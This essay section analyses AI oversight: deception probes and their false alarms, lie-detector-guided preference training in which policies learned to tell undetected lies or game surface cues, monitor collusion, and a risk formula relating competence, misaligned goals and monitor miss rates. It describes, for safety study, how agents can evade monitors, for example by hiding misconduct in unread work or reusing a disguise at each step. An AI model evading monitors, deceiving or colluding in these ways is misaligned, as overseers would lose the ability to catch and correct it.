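Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked instead for false alarms by testing two published deception probes on statements that were false but not dishonest. For example, the model was being openly sarcastic, playing a game in which the user had asked for wrong answers only, speaking as a medieval peasant, rehearsing an actor's lines or translating somebody else's lie. The probes often flagged these statements, so they seem to respond to falsehood or to scenes that resemble deception rather than to an attempt to mislead. Whether this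 matters depends on the monitor's job. A company might want any false statement from its complaints agent flagged, but a theatre company using the same probe would get frequent false alarms.

"Deception" may also be too broad a target for one detector. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares probes aimed at different kinds of deception and finds that they fall into five clusters, with similar detection patterns within each cluster. Probes for exaggeration, forgery and white lies were in the same cluster, with correlations of at least 0.84, so the name people give a type of deception is a poor guide to what its probe responds to. A team that hardened a probe from one cluster could still miss lies that only probes from another cluster detect.

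Classifiers for dangerous content can have a similar problem. Anthropic's weapons classifiers produced extra refusals on chemistry questions, which suggests that the subject itself raised their scores.

Sometimes a monitor enforces the wrong standard because its training labels are wrong. Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of the scenario prompts in DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios for measuring deception, lacked the facts needed to decide what was true. Its creators had reported 97.1% agreement with human judges. If developers trained a detector on such labels, hardening it would preserve the labellers' mistakes.

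### Wrong filters and wrong graders

When the tone detector is used only as a filter, it misclassifies individual answers but doesn't change how the agent writes. If the company trains the agent on the detector's classifications, as in the earlier example of the forged thank-you notes, the agent gets more reward for sounding gloomy. It may become more honest, since most gloomy answers are true, or it may learn to tell gloomy lies. The training also gives it a reason to stop giving people good news.

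FAR.AI has studied which of these outcomes to expect. The experiments use 65,000 invented conversations in which an AI assistant knows some awkward fact and somebody asks about it. Each conversation has a truthful answer and a deceptive one. The researchers train a lie detector on 5% of the conversations, then use it to decide who labels the rest. Answers that the detector passes go to a cheap labeller, who believes lies and tends to prefer them. Flagged answers go to an expensive labeller, who isn't fooled. The resulting preferences train a reward model, and the reward model trains the policy.

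Both labellers are simulated. A lie is worth 2 if the detector misses it and −1 if the detector catches it, and a truthful answer is worth 1. The chance that the lie wins the comparison is

P(lie preferred) = e^(value of lie) / (e^(value of lie) + e^(value of truth))

This comes to 73% for a missed lie and 12% for a caught one.

Developers have a financial reason to work this way. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies. Cundy and Gleave estimate that a detector built from 300 known lies could catch 80% of the rest, using 18,000 expensive judgements in total. The average reward for a lie would then be −0.4. If developers instead used the 18,000 judgements on randomly chosen answers, the average reward for a lie would be about 1.5, which is more than the reward for the truth.

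If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, the average value of lying is

2 × (1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

This falls below 1, the value of the truth, once *t* exceeds one third. A policy that couldn't predict which of its lies would be caught should therefore become honest with a fairly poor detector. In the 2025 experiments, a policy trained by reinforcement learning needed a much better detector. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the policy usually lied in more than 85% of its answers, probably because it had tried many answers and learned which lies would pass.

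The same procedure could make a model much more honest or much less, depending on how many lies the detector caught. The original eight-billion-parameter model lied in about 22% of its answers. After training with a detector that caught 95% of lies, it lied in 8 of 100 sampled answers. After training with a detector that caught 57%, it lied in 93% of its answers, and almost all of those lies scored below the detector's threshold. Many still scored well above honest answers, so a lower threshold could have caught them, though with more false alarms.

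The training algorithm and the penalty for departing from the original model also affected the outcome. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from fixed pairs of answers rather than answers the policy generates during training, kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detection rates. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought the rate of lying close to zero, while a weak one led to about 90% undetected lies. With the penalty almost removed, every answer began with the same formula about responding with caution, evidently because the policy had learned a surface cue that the reward model scored highly.

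In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with larger models. When the detector caught 99% of lies in the training data, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for a Llama model with one billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. These figures count every lie that scored at or below a very high fixed threshold, so the detector used in training might have flagged some of them. The researchers ran the largest model only once at each setting, but the trend at high detection rates holds without that model.

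Better detectors explain only part of the improvement. The larger models were already more honest before reinforcement learning, and in most comparisons that affected the result about as much as the reward model did. At lower detection rates, larger reward models were better at learning the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies, so scale helped the grader learn its standard, including the part that was wrong.

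The method was fragile when the detector's training data differed from the data it had to judge. With the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on the same kind of conversations flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. Hollinsworth and colleagues then tried detectors trained on other collections of true and false statements. These still caught the lies, but they also flagged between 3.7% and 14% of honest Llama answers and between 43% and 67% of honest Qwen answers. In the original method, these false alarms mainly waste money, since the expensive labeller sees that the flagged answers are true.

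Another version leaves out the expensive labeller and treats every flagged answer as a lie. The detector's false alarms then enter the training signal directly, because an honest answer also gets −1 if the detector flags it. When such an answer is compared with a lie that the detector missed, the lie wins 95% of the time instead of 73%.

In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues found no increase in undetected deception even though the detector, which caught 99% of lies, also flagged up to about half of the honest answers. The likely reason is that nearly every lie is flagged. A flagged truth therefore usually faces a flagged lie and wins half the time, while an unflagged truth wins 88% of the time, so honest answers still win about 69% of comparisons. But the rate of undetected lies doesn't show what else the policy learned. It could be telling the truth while avoiding whatever makes the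 detector flag honest answers, which Cundy and Gleave identified as the best strategy when a detector catches every lie but raises many false alarms. In their preliminary test of this version, lying increased again when the detector caught more than 90% of lies, mainly because of one badly behaved policy.

The smallest Qwen model in the 2026 study learned a cue similar to the one in the refund example. It began nearly every answer with "Unfortunately", followed by a statement that it had to inform or disclose. Many of these answers were true, so the opening apparently earned a high reward regardless of what followed it.

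All these experiments were easier than the problem a company would face. The lies always contradicted something in the conversation, so a monitor that read the text could have found them without a probe. Each comparison during labelling paired one truth with one lie, and the policies weren't reasoning models. FAR.AI advises developers to put effort into varied and representative training data for the detector before scaling up, and to train the detector on the model's own answers if those are what it will judge.

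### When the monitor is a language model or an agent

A general language model can also apply the wrong standard without having any goal of its own. When Gupta and colleagues had different judge models score the same answers and varied how they treated borderline scores, the share of answers counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also criticise studies that tell the judge the researchers are worried an answer might be harmful, which may make the judge more likely to find harm.

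A judge could also have acquired a goal, since it starts from the same kind of training as an agent. If a judge has learned to favour whatever keeps a project running, hardening it against disguises helps it recognise when an agent is falsifying test results, but it may use that ability to decide which reports to withhold. The original worry about robust competence applies here on a smaller scale, because the judge can only return a score.

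That limit disappears if the monitor can act. A company might let its monitor open files, run tests, suspend accounts and shut down other agents, because a monitor that can investigate will catch more. Hendrycks and Woodside describe an ambitious version, an automated "moral parliament" that represents several ethical views and asks people for help when it is uncertain. They suggest that it might restrain a rogue agent faster than a human could, and that having several views would make it harder to game. They also record the criticism that ethics is too unsettled to leave anything to a machine. If such a system had the wrong standard and treated any change to its rules as an attack, making it harder to fool could also make it harder for its developers to correct.

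Hendrycks and Woodside record, without endorsing it, the objection that any two agents able to reason about each other will collude. This would apply even to a monitor with a good standard. Their post contains two partial replies, that honesty and transparency both undercut collusion. An honest monitor would have to admit what it had seen if asked, and people who could read its internal computations might discover an agreement it hadn't admitted. But both replies need tools that can tell whether a model is honest, and the probes above show how easily such a tool can detect something else. Hendrycks and Woodside also list the objection that honesty tools are fragile and that future models could get around them.

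Silence also has to be worth something to the monitor, and the planted failures that Google DeepMind recommends can make it costly. Let *q* be the share of cases that are planted, *b* the monitor's gain from ignoring a real case and *c* its loss from ignoring a planted one. If it can't tell them apart, ignoring misconduct pays only when

(1 − *q*) × *b* > *q* × *c*

If 10% of cases are planted, not reporting is the better choice only when the loss is less than nine times the gain. Developers control how many cases they plant and have some control over the penalty, so they can often make reporting the better choice for a monitor that cares about the penalty at all.

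The calculation fails if the monitor can recognise the planted cases. A more capable monitor is more likely to recognise them, and training it to see through disguises might also help it do so. Collusion is also easier if the monitor and the agent are copies of one model, since they may have learned the same goal and could act on it without negotiating. Developers can reduce this risk by using a monitor from a different model family or by running a simple probe alongside the monitor. The probe can't reason about the agent, so it can't agree to collude, but developers still have to check what it has learned to detect.

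## When each kind of robustness lowers risk: a worked calculation

Suppose the company with the complaints agent has a monitor that looks for the right thing but sometimes misses it. Helping the agent cope with unfamiliar software could then reduce or increase harm, depending on how often the monitor misses and how bad each kind of failure is. A small calculation with invented numbers can show exactly how these quantities interact, though not how dangerous any real agent is.

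The company moves to software that the agent has never met. Let

- *c* be the chance that the agent's competence holds up
- *g* be the chance that its goal is wrong in this situation
- *m* be the monitor's miss rate
- *H* be the harm if the agent competently pursues a wrong goal and the monitor misses it
- *A* be the harm if the agent fails through incompetence

The expected harm is

*R* = *c* × *g* × *m* × *H* + (1 − *c*) × *A*

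A competent agent does no harm here if it has the right goal or if the monitor stops it. An incompetent agent does harm *A* whatever its goal, and the monitor doesn't reduce that harm.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, assesses risk in a similar way. For harm to occur, a model has to attempt a harmful action and the attempt has to succeed. Anthropic judges these two conditions separately, and they correspond roughly to *g* and *m*. The assessment excludes "honest mistakes", so nothing in it corresponds to *A*.

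### The threshold

If one quantity changes slightly and the others stay fixed, *R* changes at these rates:

∂*R*/∂*c* = *g* × *m* × *H* − *A*

∂*R*/∂*m* = *c* × *g* × *H*

∂*R*/∂*g* = *c* × *m* × *H*

Lowering the miss rate *m* or the chance of a wrong goal *g* never raises the expected harm *R*, because the rates for *m* and *g* are never negative. The rate for *c* can have either sign. More robust competence replaces some incompetent failures, which each cause harm *A*, with competent behaviour, which causes harm *g* × *m* × *H* on average. It raises *R* only if *g* × *m* × *H* is larger than *A*.

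Let *g* be 0.02, *H* be 1,000 and *A* be 1.

| Miss rate *m* | *g* × *m* × *H* | *R* when *c* = 0.6 | *R* when *c* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Making the agent more robustly competent raises the expected harm by 42% if the monitor misses half of the misconduct, but lowers it slightly if the monitor misses 4%. The change lowers harm when the miss rate *m* is below *A* / (*g* × *H*), which is 0.05. A good enough monitor therefore makes capability robustness safe in this model, even though the agent's goal is no more robust than before. Nearly all of the benefit still comes from the monitor, since improving it lowers *R* from 6.4 to 0.88 and the extra competence then removes only another 0.06.

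Work on the agent's goals can reach the same threshold, because *g* and *m* matter only through their product. If the monitor still misses half of the misconduct, *g* must fall from 0.02 to 0.002. If somebody runs the agent from downloaded weights with no monitor, *m* is 1 and *g* must fall to 0.001. Both kinds of work become more valuable as agents improve. Cutting *m* by 0.1 prevents 1.2 units of harm when *c* is 0.6 and 1.8 when *c* is 0.9.

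Whether extra competence raises or lowers *R* depends just as much on *A*, the harm an incompetent agent does. If that harm is zero, extra competence raises *R* unless the monitor is perfect or the goal is certain to be right. For a driving system that fails in snow, *A* might be 50. Raising *c* from 0.6 to 0.9 then cuts *R* from 26 to 14, even with the monitor that misses half. Some of the disagreement about whether capability robustness is dangerous may come from people picturing systems whose incompetence does different amounts of harm.

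### Side effects that use up the gain

Work on a safeguard can affect the agent through shared models and methods, a better training signal, or an earlier release. Suppose a project lowers *m* from 0.5 to 0.4. If nothing else changes, *R* falls from 6.4 to 5.2. But if the project also makes the agent's competence more robust, *c* rises from 0.6. With *m* at 0.4, *R* = 1 + 7*c*, so *R* returns to 6.4 when *c* reaches about 0.77.

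This side effect can't cancel the whole gain from a large enough improvement in the monitor, because *c* can't exceed 1. When *c* is 1, *R* is 20*m*, so the improvement is large enough once *m* is below 0.32.

Wider use can still raise total harm. *Embedding safety in ML development* names misalignment, optimization and influence as the three things that make an AI system dangerous, but the formula for a single situation doesn't include influence. Suppose *m* falls to 0.25 and *R* to 3.4, and the company is so reassured that it runs the agent in twice as many situations. Total harm rises from 6.4 to 6.8 per original situation. The company may still think this a good trade, since it gets twice the work done at about half the harm per task, but people who bear the harm without using the service are slightly worse off.

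The harm from each competent failure can also grow. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned model so far and said its monitoring had improved. It still judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", because the model was much more capable and people gave it more autonomy. The formula can reproduce this combination. If *g* falls to 0.015, *m* falls to 0.4 and *c* rises to 0.9, *R* drops from 6.4 to 5.5. But giving the agent access to more of the company's systems could raise *H*, and a rise of about 17% would bring *R* back to 6.4.

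The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's mountaineering analogy, in which a careful, seasoned guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice. The seasoned guide can take them up harder mountains, where a slip does more harm.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats *c* and *m* as independent, but a more competent agent may be better at getting past its monitor. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's skill in software engineering and computer security makes it more capable of working around restrictions. In the table's favourable case, where *c* rises from 0.6 to 0.9, an increase in *m* from 0.04 to about 0.043 is enough to cancel the benefit of the extra competence. If *m* doubles to 0.08, *R* rises from 0.88 to 1.54. The monitor therefore has to improve as the agent becomes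 more competent.

Training the agent against the monitor can change *g* in either direction, as it did in the lie-detector experiments. Halving *m* is worthwhile only if *g* less than doubles. If *m* falls to 0.25 but the training raises *g* to 0.05, *R* rises from 6.4 to 7.9. Training can also raise *m* by teaching the agent to evade the monitor.

False alarms are missing too, so by the formula a company should simply flag everything.

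Serious harm may also take many steps. Suppose it takes ten, and *c* is the chance of getting each one right. An agent with *c* at 0.6 completes all ten about 0.6% of the time, while one at 0.9 does so about 35% of the time. If the monitor misses the whole plan half the time, and any failed plan causes a loss of *A*, *R* rises from about 1.05 to 4.1. The threshold doesn't change, but crossing it leads to a much larger loss. Robust competence would therefore remove the protection that comes from agents getting steps wrong. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, describes one of the company's arguments as relying on this kind of protection, because current models aren't capable enough to get right everything that a catastrophe would require.

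A long plan also gives the monitor more chances to catch the agent. If the monitor misses each step half the time and the misses are independent, it misses every step of a ten-step plan about one time in a thousand. But an agent that has found a working disguise can use it at every step, so the monitor might easily miss all ten.

Adding a second monitor raises the same difficulty. Two monitors that each miss 20% of misconduct would together miss 4% if their errors were independent, which is just below the threshold in the example. If the second misses half of what the first misses, together they miss 10%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become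 more similar as the models become more capable, after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The main measure in *Correlated Errors* is how often two models agree on a multiple-choice question when both are wrong, which does not show how often two monitors would overlook the same sabotage, but the result is still a good reason not to multiply their miss rates.

Anthropic expects a misaligned model to attack more than once if it attacks at all, which would give the company several chances to catch it and undo any damage that can be undone. Suppose the model has *n* good opportunities and an independent chance *a* of attacking at each. The chance of exactly one attack is

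*n* × *a* × (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻¹

With 100 opportunities, the probability of exactly one attack is never more than 37%, which it reaches when *a* is 1%. Anthropic points out that even then, a model is more likely to attack either never or at least twice, but "never" accounts for most of that probability. Among models with this *a* that attack at all, 58% attack only once, and the share is higher if *a* is lower. The argument is much stronger for a model that attacks often than for one that waits for an exceptional opportunity.

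A monitor also misses everything it doesn't read. If it covers a share *k* of the agent's work, the effective miss rate is

1 − *k* × (1 − *m*)

A monitor that reads 90% of the work and misses 4% of what it reads has an effective miss rate of 13.6%. To stay below 5%, it would have to read about 99%. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic expects coverage gaps in its agent monitoring to act like a fixed loss of accuracy, because Mythos Preview doesn't seem to know where they are. An agent that did know could confine its misconduct to the unread work, where the effective miss rate would be 100%.

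### Which quantities anyone has measured

The miss rate is the best measured of the five, but only on examples that testers made or collected. One of Anthropic's monitors missed 3% of one set of sabotage attempts, but it missed nearly all attempts that used the best attack strategy a METR staff member devised. The miss rate could therefore be below a 5% threshold or far above it, depending on the agent's strategy.

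Developers have only indirect measures of *g*. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour than Opus 5 on an automated audit, and less than Mythos 5. Such results help to compare models, but they don't give the probability that a model's goal will be wrong in a situation the audit didn't cover. In one exercise, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to put faults into code, but only after several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed the problem, but the company's monitoring detected the harmful behaviour, so at least in that case, failing to measure *g* did not leave the company unprotected.

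Testers can measure *c* for any change of conditions they can build, as researchers did when they moved the coin in CoinRun, but not for changes nobody has thought of. A company could estimate *A* from its records of accidents and outages. *H* is a guess for a catastrophe, because no agent has caused one.

Anthropic's August report multiplies the probability of misalignment, the expected harm if it occurs and the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents, which is very close to *g* × *H* × *m*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the report, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity and accepts it "if you could measure these things". Anthropic rates the factors in words. For misalignment that affects a wide range of a model's behaviour without anyone knowing, the summary in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the probability as very low and the unprevented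 fraction as somewhat low, but does not rate the harm.

The company's overall rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" in August, which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes to recent cybersecurity incidents. Neither rating shows whether a more robustly competent agent would do more or less harm, because that depends on how *g* × *m* × *H* compares with *A*. The August assessment also excludes honest mistakes.
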